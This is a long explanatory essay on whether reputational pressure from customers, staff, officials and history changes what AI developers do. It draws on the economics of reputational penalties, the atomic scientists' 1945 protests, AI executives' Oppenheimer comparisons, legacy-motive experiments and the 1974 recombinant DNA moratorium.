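# Does reputational pressure change what AI developers do?

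## How the judgement of others could reach a decision at an AI company

Reputational pressure is the expectation that others will think worse of a person or company because of a decision, and will act on that opinion. Companies that build advanced AI face it from customers, journalists, their own engineers, legislators, and people who tell them that history will judge them. Critics rely on it partly because laws on training and releasing AI models arrived late and still leave many decisions to the companies.

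People who follow the industry disagree about how much reputational pressure achieves. Some think an AI company depends so heavily on scarce staff and on trust that a bad reputation would hurt it quickly. Others think investors have put in so much money that managers have little choice but to pursue profit, so criticism changes what a company publishes about itself but does not delay its products. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what the company would have done without the pressure, which nobody observes directly.

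An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging two of its research groups, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains models for those services and has released some for anyone to download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok.

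### Who judges, and what they can withhold

An audience is a group whose opinion may matter to a developer, mainly because of what the group can withhold. Customers can buy elsewhere. Employees can leave, refuse a project or turn down a job offer, which hurts the developer most when few people have the skills. Investors can keep their capital or charge more for it. Officials can refuse a licence, a government contract or consent for a data centre. Fellow scientists can withhold invitations, collaboration and their respect, which is hard to earn. The general public has little of this power directly and acts through the other groups, as shoppers and voters.

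Historical judgement is the verdict that later generations are expected to pass on people alive now. The only thing those generations can withhold is a good name after death. The legacy motive is the wish to be judged well by them, and psychologists have studied it in experiments. This motive can influence a chief executive or a researcher, but it will never appear in a company's accounts.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to AI. Most of a developer's audiences meet only part of it. A newspaper reader can judge the company, but the company doesn't owe that reader an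 explanation, and cancelling one subscription has little effect. A regulator that can demand documents meets the full definition.

### When a bad name costs more than changing course

Suppose a company would profit from something that one of its audiences dislikes. It has a financial reason to change course when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the audience notices and reacts, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of changing. (Strictly, p should be the amount by which changing course lowers that probability. If people would condemn the company either way, changing buys it nothing.)

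In an example with invented numbers, a developer could delay a new model by three months for further safety tests, which would cost it $200 million in sales (C). If it skips the tests and this becomes known, it expects to lose $1.5 billion in cancelled contracts and departing staff. When the chance of discovery (p) is 10%, the expected loss is $150 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company releases the model on time. An outside tester then gains access to the company's records, which raises p to 20% without changing anyone's opinion of skipped tests. The expected loss is now $300 million, so the company waits.

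The calculation changes if a rival will release a similar model on the original date regardless. Customers who sign with the rival during those three months may never come back, and the company estimates that lasting loss at $250 million. This raises C to $450 million, which is more than the expected loss of $300 million. The company would now wait only if p exceeded 30%, the ratio of C to L, up from about 13%. The rival may also reduce L, because disgusted customers have nowhere better to go if every supplier skips the tests. This is one argument for aiming a demand at the whole industry at once, because C falls back towards $200 million if every company waits.

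The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide have their own versions of p, L and C, which include bonuses, friendships and shame. Pressure could therefore be too weak to change the company's calculation and still sway the director who holds the deciding vote. The opposite can also happen, when shareholders bear a loss that the responsible manager escapes.

### What fraud and pollution cost the companies responsible

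Economists have tried to measure L, which they call the reputational penalty. It is the money a company loses because others trust it less, not counting fines and damages.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 cases of false accounting brought from 1978 to 2002 by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. They measured how far each firm's shares moved relative to the whole market on the days when news of its case came out, from the first sign of trouble to the settlement. Shares fell by an average of 25% at the first sign of trouble. Across all the dates, the 384 firms with usable share-price and accounting data lost an average of 38%, and $152.5 billion in total.

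Part of such a fall only corrects an inflated share price. If investors value a firm with $100 of assets at $150, and its managers overstate the assets by $10, the shares rise to $165. They will drop back to $150 when the truth comes out, even if everyone trusts the firm as much as before. Karpoff and his co-authors estimated this correction at $37.4 billion, based on the assets that each firm later wrote off. Fines came to $5.0 billion and settlements with shareholders to $8.6 billion. Subtracting all three leaves a reputational penalty of $101.5 billion, which is two thirds of the total fall and about seven and a half times the fines and settlements combined.

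The figure is a remainder, so it includes every loss that Karpoff and colleagues could not assign elsewhere. Some of these losses, such as the management time an investigation uses up and the cost of new internal controls, don't require anyone to think worse of the firm, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. Still, when they raised the multiple behind the share-price correction by half, lost reputation remained more than five times the legal penalties. Among the 194 firms that survived the process, reputation's share of the loss was higher, at 73%.

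The penalty also made up a larger share of the loss at firms that spent on research and at firms with large intangible assets, although the statistical support for both is moderate. The proposed explanation is that such firms depend on implicit contracts, which are understandings about quality and future support that would be costly to write down and enforce. AI developers fit that description closely. If the pattern carries over, they have a lot to lose when customers and investors feel cheated.

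There is much less evidence about p, the chance of being caught. The number of enforcement cases equalled 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts over the period. If half of those restatements were innocent, about 80% of the dishonest ones led to a case. Karpoff and his co-authors call these very rough estimates, and they know of no solid figure for how often regulators catch false accounting. Even a large penalty may not deter. Every firm in the sample falsified its books anyway, perhaps because the managers thought p was low or expected shareholders to carry the loss. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from firms that were tempted and held back, and lists of enforcement cases don't include them.

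The results for pollution look different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) asked whether firms that break environmental law lose more than their legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, they examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured the share-price movement over two days around the first press report of each, and compared it with the fines, which were on record for 148 of them. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and varied with their size. Investors therefore seem to have priced in very little beyond the fine.

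Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated that analysis and confirmed its result, then applied the same analysis to more recent cases. The price falls in those cases were smaller, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Victims who are not customers

The usual explanation is that the reputational penalty depends on who is harmed. A customer who learns that a supplier lied in its accounts has reason to doubt its warranty. A lender worries about repayment and raises the interest rate. Both are protecting themselves, and the reputational penalty is the sum of many such adjustments. A family harmed by pollution from a factory upstream may never have bought anything from it, so they have no orders to cancel, and the factory's customers still get the same product at the same price. Economists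 call this third-party harm, meaning harm to people who don't buy from, work for or invest in the company that causes it.

Fraud and pollution differ in more than their victims, so comparing them is limited evidence that the choice of victim matters. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, had a better comparison, because they could observe harm to customers and investors and harm to third parties under a single country's financial regulators. The British authorities also announced each case only once, with complete information about the penalty, so the researchers didn't have to add up price movements over several dates. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, and they followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors but not misconduct that harmed third parties. A 2011 working paper of the same title,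 by Armour and colleagues, even found a weakly positive effect on share prices when the authorities fined a firm for third-party harm. That effect is too weak to support much of a conclusion, but it gives no sign of a reputational penalty.

*CEJS Fellowship Summary*, by Wehrly, sets out the standard theory that the expected total penalty for an illegal act, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm it does to society. Where the reputational penalty is small, the legal penalty has to make up the difference. Armour and his co-authors accordingly argued on VoxEU, an economic policy site, for much heavier regulatory penalties in third-party cases. But the law may not supply such penalties reliably. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of the variation in what polluters had to pay.

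If this research applies to AI, reputational pressure should be weakest where the possible harm is greatest. A developer that leaks its customers' files, or sells a model that doesn't do its job, harms people who pay it and should expect its reputation to suffer. But in the catastrophes that worry many researchers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or AI agents disabling a power grid, most of the victims would have no dealings with the developer.

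The p × L > C condition also fits catastrophes poorly. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits L, but the harm may be far greater. The penalties in these studies also came after the misconduct, as news of it reached investors, whereas preventing a catastrophe requires companies to respond to a risk before it has hurt anybody. Nguyen and colleagues repeat a complaint from earlier work on AI policy that organisations attend to accountability only once their reputation has suffered.

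These findings may not apply to AI developers, since none of the studies covers one. The method needs a daily share price, which a privately held company does not have, and share price movements at Google or Meta reflect advertising at least as much as AI. A large enough disaster would also harm many paying customers, who would then react as customers do.

### Employees and officials as stand-ins

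One serious objection to the prediction is that other people may act on behalf of third parties. An engineer can resign over the risk of a biological attack without being a victim of one. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good reputation for safety to help a company attract the best staff and the most customers, and they cite surveys in which majorities worried about AI and supported work on safety. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, and that this was an important motive. A company that recruits people by promising to reduce such risks will employ people who take a breach of that promise personally. Officials can also act for third parties, by making a company that harms strangers face a fine, a lost contract or a new law. The pollution results are consistent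 with this, since the polluters' losses were about the size of the penalties that officials and courts imposed.

Polluting firms also had employees with consciences and neighbours who voted, yet on average their stock market losses were no larger than their legal penalties. For AI staff to make a difference, they would have to be harder to replace than the staff of a chemical plant, or more worried about what their employer does. They would also have to be willing to act on that advantage or worry, and an engineer who holds valuable shares in the company has a strong reason to stay. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they thought it unclear how such values would shape research priorities, and they expected that companies might grow more profit-driven as the stakes rose. When officials impose a penalty, the pressure on the company is legal,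 but reputation may have played a part earlier if the officials acted to avoid being seen doing nothing.

The reply therefore makes the prediction uncertain but doesn't overturn it. It does give something definite to look for, namely cases where staff or officials who were not harmed themselves penalized a developer because of harm to outsiders.

### Changed words and changed conduct

For a company under pressure, issuing a statement is easier than changing its conduct. A symbolic change is a new statement, principle or promise that leaves conduct as it was. A substantive change is a change in a product, contract, disclosure, training run or release that outsiders can check.

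The invented example shows why a company might choose the cheap option. In the version without the rival, where p is 20%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $300 million, and delaying the model costs $200 million. Suppose that a well-written set of safety principles costs $5 million and calms enough people to halve L, to $750 million. The expected cost is then $5 million plus 20% of $750 million, or $155 million, so the company publishes the principles and releases the model on time, even though the pressure was strong enough to satisfy p × L > C. The condition is therefore necessary for a substantive change on financial grounds, but not sufficient.

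A published promise can matter later because it gives employees and reporters a standard to hold the company to, and breaking it may anger people more than silence would have. If so, the principles that lowered L when they were published will raise it if the company is caught ignoring them. The size of that increase depends on whether the promise is specific enough to break, and a statement like "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to break.

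Criticism may also make people less careful. Nguyen and colleagues draw on psychological theories of motivation to propose that sanctions, in which they include public criticism, make the people who build AI systems feel less competent and less free. Those people would then take less initiative in explaining and justifying their decisions, while rewards would have the opposite effect. They planned an experiment to test this hypothesis but reported no results.

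### How to tell whether pressure was the cause

A company that changes course after an outcry has not necessarily changed because of it. The first clue is timing. The change should come after the pressure, and a shorter gap is stronger evidence of a link, unless internal documents show that managers had already decided on the change. Even a short gap can mislead, because companies sometimes announce under pressure what they had already planned, and critics sometimes pick a target that is about to give way.

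A comparison group helps show whether criticism changed a company's behaviour. If the companies that critics named changed and similar companies that they left alone did not, the criticism probably made a difference. If both groups changed, the cause is more likely to be something that affected the whole industry, such as a new law or a fall in costs. Economists who measure the effects of publicity in other industries can sometimes compare hundreds of firms. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the comparison group may be a single rival, which will also have seen the criticism and may have responded to it.

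AI developers' decisions often have several possible explanations besides reputation. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback. None dealt with the risks of many AI systems interacting, or with how to control a system that its developer cannot trust. Reputation could explain this imbalance, since training on human feedback stops a chatbot from insulting its users in public. But the same technique also makes the chatbot more helpful, so a company indifferent to its reputation would have paid for the research anyway. Delaney and colleagues also consider regulation as a possible explanation. When several motives favor the same decision, the most informative cases are those in which a company gave up money without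 being legally required to.

The last question is whether the change survived once attention moved on. When reporters turn to another story, p falls, and the p × L > C condition implies that a company that changed only because of p should drift back to its old practice. It will keep the change if going back has become difficult in the meantime, because it has signed a contract or dismantled a product, or because a legislature has written the new practice into law.

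## The atomic scientists and the verdict of history

In 1945 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to change how the United States would use it, partly because they expected other nations to judge the country harshly. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves, with laboratories at Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the University of Chicago. The army could not easily replace them, and they spoke up for people in Japanese cities with whom they had no dealings. Their effort is therefore an early test of whether employees can represent the interests of third parties.

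### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalls an evening in March 1944 when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of that year Rotblat knew that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat refuted it easily, because the agents had put dates on conversations they had invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.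 He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and they put off the question of its future until peace came. Others agreed with him that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide. He based this on conversations, not a survey. For those who feared for their careers, reputational pressure was a reason to stay, because they cared more about what future employers would think of them than about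 how later generations would judge them.

The order to keep quiet took away most of his resignation's influence, because colleagues who thought he had gone home to look for his wife had no reason to ask themselves whether they should leave too.

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic matters, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago, where seven scientists under James Franck wrote a reply in about ten days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the premise that the bomb could not stay secret. Scientists abroad knew the basic physics, and other countries would catch up within years. The United States, with its industry and population crowded into a few cities, would then be an easy target.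 Its safety therefore depended on an international agreement to control the weapon, and the main obstacle was mistrust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would find it very hard to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the consent of the United Nations and the American public. For readers who thought an agreement unlikely, they argued that revealing the bomb would start an arms race, and that the United States should delay the start to lengthen its lead. They also expected the objection that Congress and taxpayers would want something for their money. They answered that the army held large stocks of poison gas it didn't use, and that polls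 showed the public would disapprove of using the gas even to shorten the war.

Franck and his colleagues were warning of a practical harm from a bad reputation, which was that the United States could lose a treaty if foreign governments thought badly of it. They went further in a line that the project's censors inked out and then typed over. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it and found that the scientists feared other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany" (he is not quite certain of the word "nascent"). The line contained no technical secret. Several other passages that the censors had the scientists remove before publication in 1946 were also purely political, and Wellerstein suspects that officials had the debates over atomic control in mind. If he is right, the government cared enough about its reputation after the bombings to have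 the report edited.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) adds that Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Historians do not know whether Stimson saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later said the scientists felt surrounded by a "soundproof wall".

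### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the American bomb project in 1939, was one of the seven members of Franck's committee. After the committee's report failed, he wrote a petition to President Truman. In his cover letter to colleagues at the other sites (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he still wanted a large number of scientists on record. He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although a German who protested risked prison or death. He argued that scientists in America would have much less of an excuse for staying silent, because they risked only their superiors' displeasure.

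Szilard and 69 co-signers in Chicago asked for less in the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) than he had in his first draft. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They warned that a country that set the precedent of using it might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The signers included Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, and an assistant director of the laboratory, but many others were junior chemists, junior physicists and research assistants.

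A version of the petition that circulated at Oak Ridge collected 67 signatures before the military stopped it as a security risk. Edward Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos, but he first asked the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller did not circulate it, and later said he was ashamed to have given in.

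Compton meanwhile had the Chicago laboratory polled, and Daniels reported the result to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Section chiefs showed the members of their groups, one person at a time, a list of five options, and each person put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. About two thirds of the academic staff they approached took part.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
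|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
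| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Although 83% chose some kind of demonstration, as opponents of the bombing can point out, the most popular option was a *military* demonstration in Japan. That could mean dropping the bomb on a Japanese base, and some voters may have had in mind something close to what happened. Only 19 of the 150 voters (13%) chose an option that ruled out military use in that war. The poll shows wide support for giving Japan another chance to surrender and much less for the island demonstration Franck proposed.

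### Why the decision stood

One explanation is that the petition never reached Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman read it. Secrecy also meant that voters, churches and newspapers could not object. Szilard noted in his covering letter that the American people did not know a choice was coming.

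But some influential people heard the argument and rejected it, so delivery was probably not the whole problem. The Interim Committee had a panel of four scientific advisers: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) fairly summarised the fear that using the bomb would harm later negotiations. They sided, however, with colleagues who wanted to use it to save American lives, and wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems. Officials who wanted to go ahead could now cite four of the country's most respected physicists against Franck's committee of seven.

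The scientists' bargaining power had also shrunk. The final petition was dated 17 July, the day after the army tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and by then the army could have done without most of the signatories. A mass resignation in 1943 would have been harder for the army to absorb, but at that time the scientists were afraid of a German bomb.

It isn't even clear whose mind the scientists needed to change. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes the dispute among historians. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real decision between diplomacy and force, whereas Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption he had inherited that the United States would use the bomb. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use it. Ross's review of that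 book, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes a project that by then could proceed without the president's input. If so, the scientists who petitioned the president were appealing to someone who didn't think he had a decision to make.

Some officials worried about how others would judge the bombing. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, spoke of the "opprobrium" that might follow if the United States used such force without enough thought. Two days later the Interim Committee nevertheless agreed that the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Stimson got Kyoto, a former imperial capital, taken off the target list, where it had been first. He feared, according to his diary, that destroying it would embitter the Japanese and drive them towards the Soviet Union, which is close to a concern about reputation.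 That concern may have spared Kyoto, but the United States then bombed another city instead.

The scientists faced reputational pressure themselves. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the archives, found two later lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates many of them had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signatories worked on weapons after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others still objected. Szilard had told his colleagues that they risked only displeasure, which was roughly true for someone as famous as he was.

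### What the scientists changed after the war

Most of the atomic scientists supported the bombings at first, and according to the American Physical Society, elation came before remorse. Remorse by itself achieved little. After Oppenheimer told Truman in person that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman called him a crybaby in a letter.

The scientists had more effect when they organised. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have left the military with much of the control over atomic energy. The project had brought large numbers of scientists together, and those at the various sites telegraphed each other and campaigned against the bill. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put a civilian commission in charge, and it became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Rabinowitch had the Franck Report declassified during this campaign. An officer who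 handled his request thought the scientists wanted to show they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. Rabinowitch also edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which grew out of Franck's committee.

The scientists had the same expertise and much the same opinions as in July, but they could now speak in public, and everyone knew when Congress would vote. Truman also wanted to keep the bomb out of military hands, so a civilian commission might have come about without the scientists, perhaps in a weaker form.

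The success was also partial. As Wellerstein (2012) points out in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the Act created a sweeping new class of secrets called "restricted data", although many of the scientists had campaigned for openness. Full civilian custody of the weapons lasted only until the Korean War, when Truman transferred a small number to the military. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. Forty years later, he still could not promise that he would act differently if the same situation arose.

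### Oppenheimer's name in the AI industry

AI leaders often compare themselves with the atomic scientists, or let others do it. They draw at least two opposing lessons from the comparison.

One lesson from the atomic scientists is caution. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Gardels's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered in 2023 whether he had done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. But earlier that year Altman had paraphrased Oppenheimer to the *New York Times*, saying that technology happens because it is possible, a view that makes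 any one person's restraint seem pointless. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carried a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much", and he has called for new international institutions to share it.

The other lesson is a duty to win. Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, grew up in Los Alamos. According to The National, he told a Washington think tank that year that his upbringing had shaped his view that the United States had to be ahead of China in AI. He had visited Chinese AI companies, found them all working on facial recognition and surveillance, and concluded that he and his colleagues had "a moral imperative" to support the American side. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appealed to history without mentioning the bomb when he spoke in Paris in February 2025. He predicted that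 people would look back on this as the start of "a golden age of innovation" and said the biggest risk could be missing out.

In *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, Pillay (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife". In his view, humanity might lose control of AI if companies build it too fast, and authoritarian countries could win if they build it too slowly. Anyone who accepts both risks can cite the atomic bomb to justify either a delay or a launch.

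Outsiders have drawn further lessons from the same story. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, thinks of the moment when the builders realise they are losing control of their invention. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, argues that elected governments should decide how the military uses such a technology and that a private company should not impose conditions on them. Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in the technology industry and so is not a neutral judge of who should control it.

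These statements are poor evidence that the comparison affects decisions. Most are remarks to journalists or audiences that the speakers could make without giving anything up, and no speaker names a model they delayed because of the comparison. Hinton is an exception, since he resigned from a senior job. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Pillay that she often saw a disconnect between leaders' public idealism and the business logic behind their decisions. She said that AI teams had skipped steps several times to beat a competitor to a launch date.

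Rotblat could also have used Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work. The bomb project went on without him, so his leaving made no visible difference to the result. But whether the excuse is true depends on how many other people could have done the work, and how soon. A founder who speeds up a technology by two years makes a difference even if it would have arrived eventually, because others lose two years to prepare. Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to build the bomb whatever the United States did, but they still wanted a delay for a similar reason.

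### Experiments on wanting to be remembered well

Psychologists have tested whether the legacy motive changes behaviour, although on much smaller decisions. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) asked some participants to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Participants could then give part of a small cash bonus to an environmental charity. Those who had written the essay gave more than a control group, and also expressed firmer belief in climate change and stronger intentions to protect the environment. In a pilot study for the same paper, people who cared more about their legacy also reported greener behaviour, but this correlation could have other causes.

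Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, an organisational researcher at Duke University, has studied decisions that affect later generations. People usually give less to someone in the future than to someone in the present. In *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), she and her colleagues reported that this tendency reversed when they first made participants think about death. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2010), Wade-Benzoni, Harris Sondak and Adam Galinsky described six experiments on dividing benefits or burdens between the present and the future. Participants were more generous to later generations when dividing burdens than when dividing benefits, and they felt more guilt and responsibility. If that applies to AI, an executive who sees the technology as a gift to humanity will think less about complaints from later generations than one who sees it as a danger he is passing on.

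Research on thoughts of death has been hard to replicate. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues had a group of laboratories repeat a well-known experiment in which reminders of death had made Americans more hostile to a critic of their country, but they did not find the effect. This doesn't refute Wade-Benzoni's 2012 result, because the experiment measured patriotism and not generosity, but her result relies on the same kind of reminder and needs independent confirmation. The essay task that Zaval and her co-authors used doesn't rely on reminders of death.

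Even if all of these effects are real, the experiments were very different from a decision at an AI company. The participants gave away part of a windfall minutes after an experimenter had made them think about their legacy. They had no rivals, investors or staff with shares. A three-month delay would cost the invented developer in the previous section $200 million, and the experiments don't show how the effect changes as the cost rises.

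In one respect, though, the motive might be stronger in a company. The participants paid for their good name with their own money, whereas a chief executive who delays a model spends mostly shareholders' money and keeps the credit. An executive with firm control over the company could so act on a concern for their legacy at little personal expense, at least until the board or the investors objected.

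The experiments also left out the hardest part, which is working out which actions will be remembered well. Almost everyone considers a donation to an environmental charity a good deed, so participants who wanted to be remembered well knew what to do. An AI executive has to guess whether later generations will honour the person who waited or the one who developed the technology first.

### What a later verdict can and cannot do

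The history of the bomb suggests that guesses about how history will judge a decision are unreliable. More than eighty years later, historians still argue over whether the bombings were necessary and whether Truman decided on them at all. He was known as the man who dropped the bomb, but in Wellerstein's account he was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. A decision-maker in 1945 could not have known which of these verdicts to fear, and no one today knows which will prevail in another eighty years.

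People can also influence how history judges them. After John Hersey's *Hiroshima* unsettled American readers in 1946, Stimson published a defence of the bombings in *Harper's* that shaped the debate for years. In the mid-1990s the National Air and Space Museum planned an exhibition about the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, and cut it back drastically after protests from the Air Force Association. An AI company that wins will have even better means of telling its own story, since people may use its products to look up the history.

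Then there is the direction in which the motive pushes. Suppose that going faster raises the chance of a disaster by *a* and lowers the chance of losing to a rival by *b*. If the executive expects posterity to blame him by an amount *A* for the disaster and *B* for losing, his concern for his legacy favours speed when

b × B > a × A

Suppose, for illustration, that going faster adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster and takes twenty points off the chance of losing. Someone who cares only about his future reputation would not slow down unless he thought people would blame him more than twenty times as much for the disaster as for losing. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame him, so he would give human extinction no weight.

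Two historians object to the very idea of appealing to history's judgement. Joan Wallach Scott, in *On the Judgment of History* (2020), examines the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and the American movement for reparations for slavery. She argues that people who trust in history's judgement assume that history moves towards justice and that states will deliver it, and the record supports neither assumption very well. Priya Satia, in *Time's Monster* (2020), argues that officials and thinkers in the British Empire who believed in progress could excuse conquest and violence because they expected the results to vindicate them later. In her view, the idea of history as judge eased the consciences of people who might otherwise have stopped.

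Satia's charge fits Pichai's golden age well and Wang's moral imperative nearly as well, because both men use a good outcome that has not happened yet to justify what their companies are doing now. The charge fits Szilard badly. He asked his colleagues, while there was still time to act, whether they met a standard they already applied to ordinary Germans. He did not ask them to wait for a verdict or guess at one. Thinking about later judgement in this way lets people check themselves for double standards without relying on a theory of progress or a forecast. It also gives them a reason to write down what they knew and when.

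That is probably the best reply to Scott and Satia, though it justifies only part of what people hope for from history. Szilard's test can show someone that he is making an excuse, but it can't make him stop, and the people it persuaded in July 1945 were not the ones giving orders.

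## Biologists who paused their own research

Since 1974 biologists have tried several times to hold back a line of research before it hurt anyone. They had an advantage over the atomic scientists because they could speak in public and mostly had to persuade one another. They held back in three of the four best-known episodes, but in the other a scientist went ahead against the stated view of his field.

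### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that an altered strain might escape and spread. After a conference in 1973 they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to lead a committee, which published its response in *Science* in July 1974.

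In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider having guidelines written, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

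Only eleven people signed, but they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, so the people making the request were giving up experiments of their own. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

Many biologists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". That is hard to verify, since a laboratory that ran a forbidden experiment would have had good reason to keep quiet.

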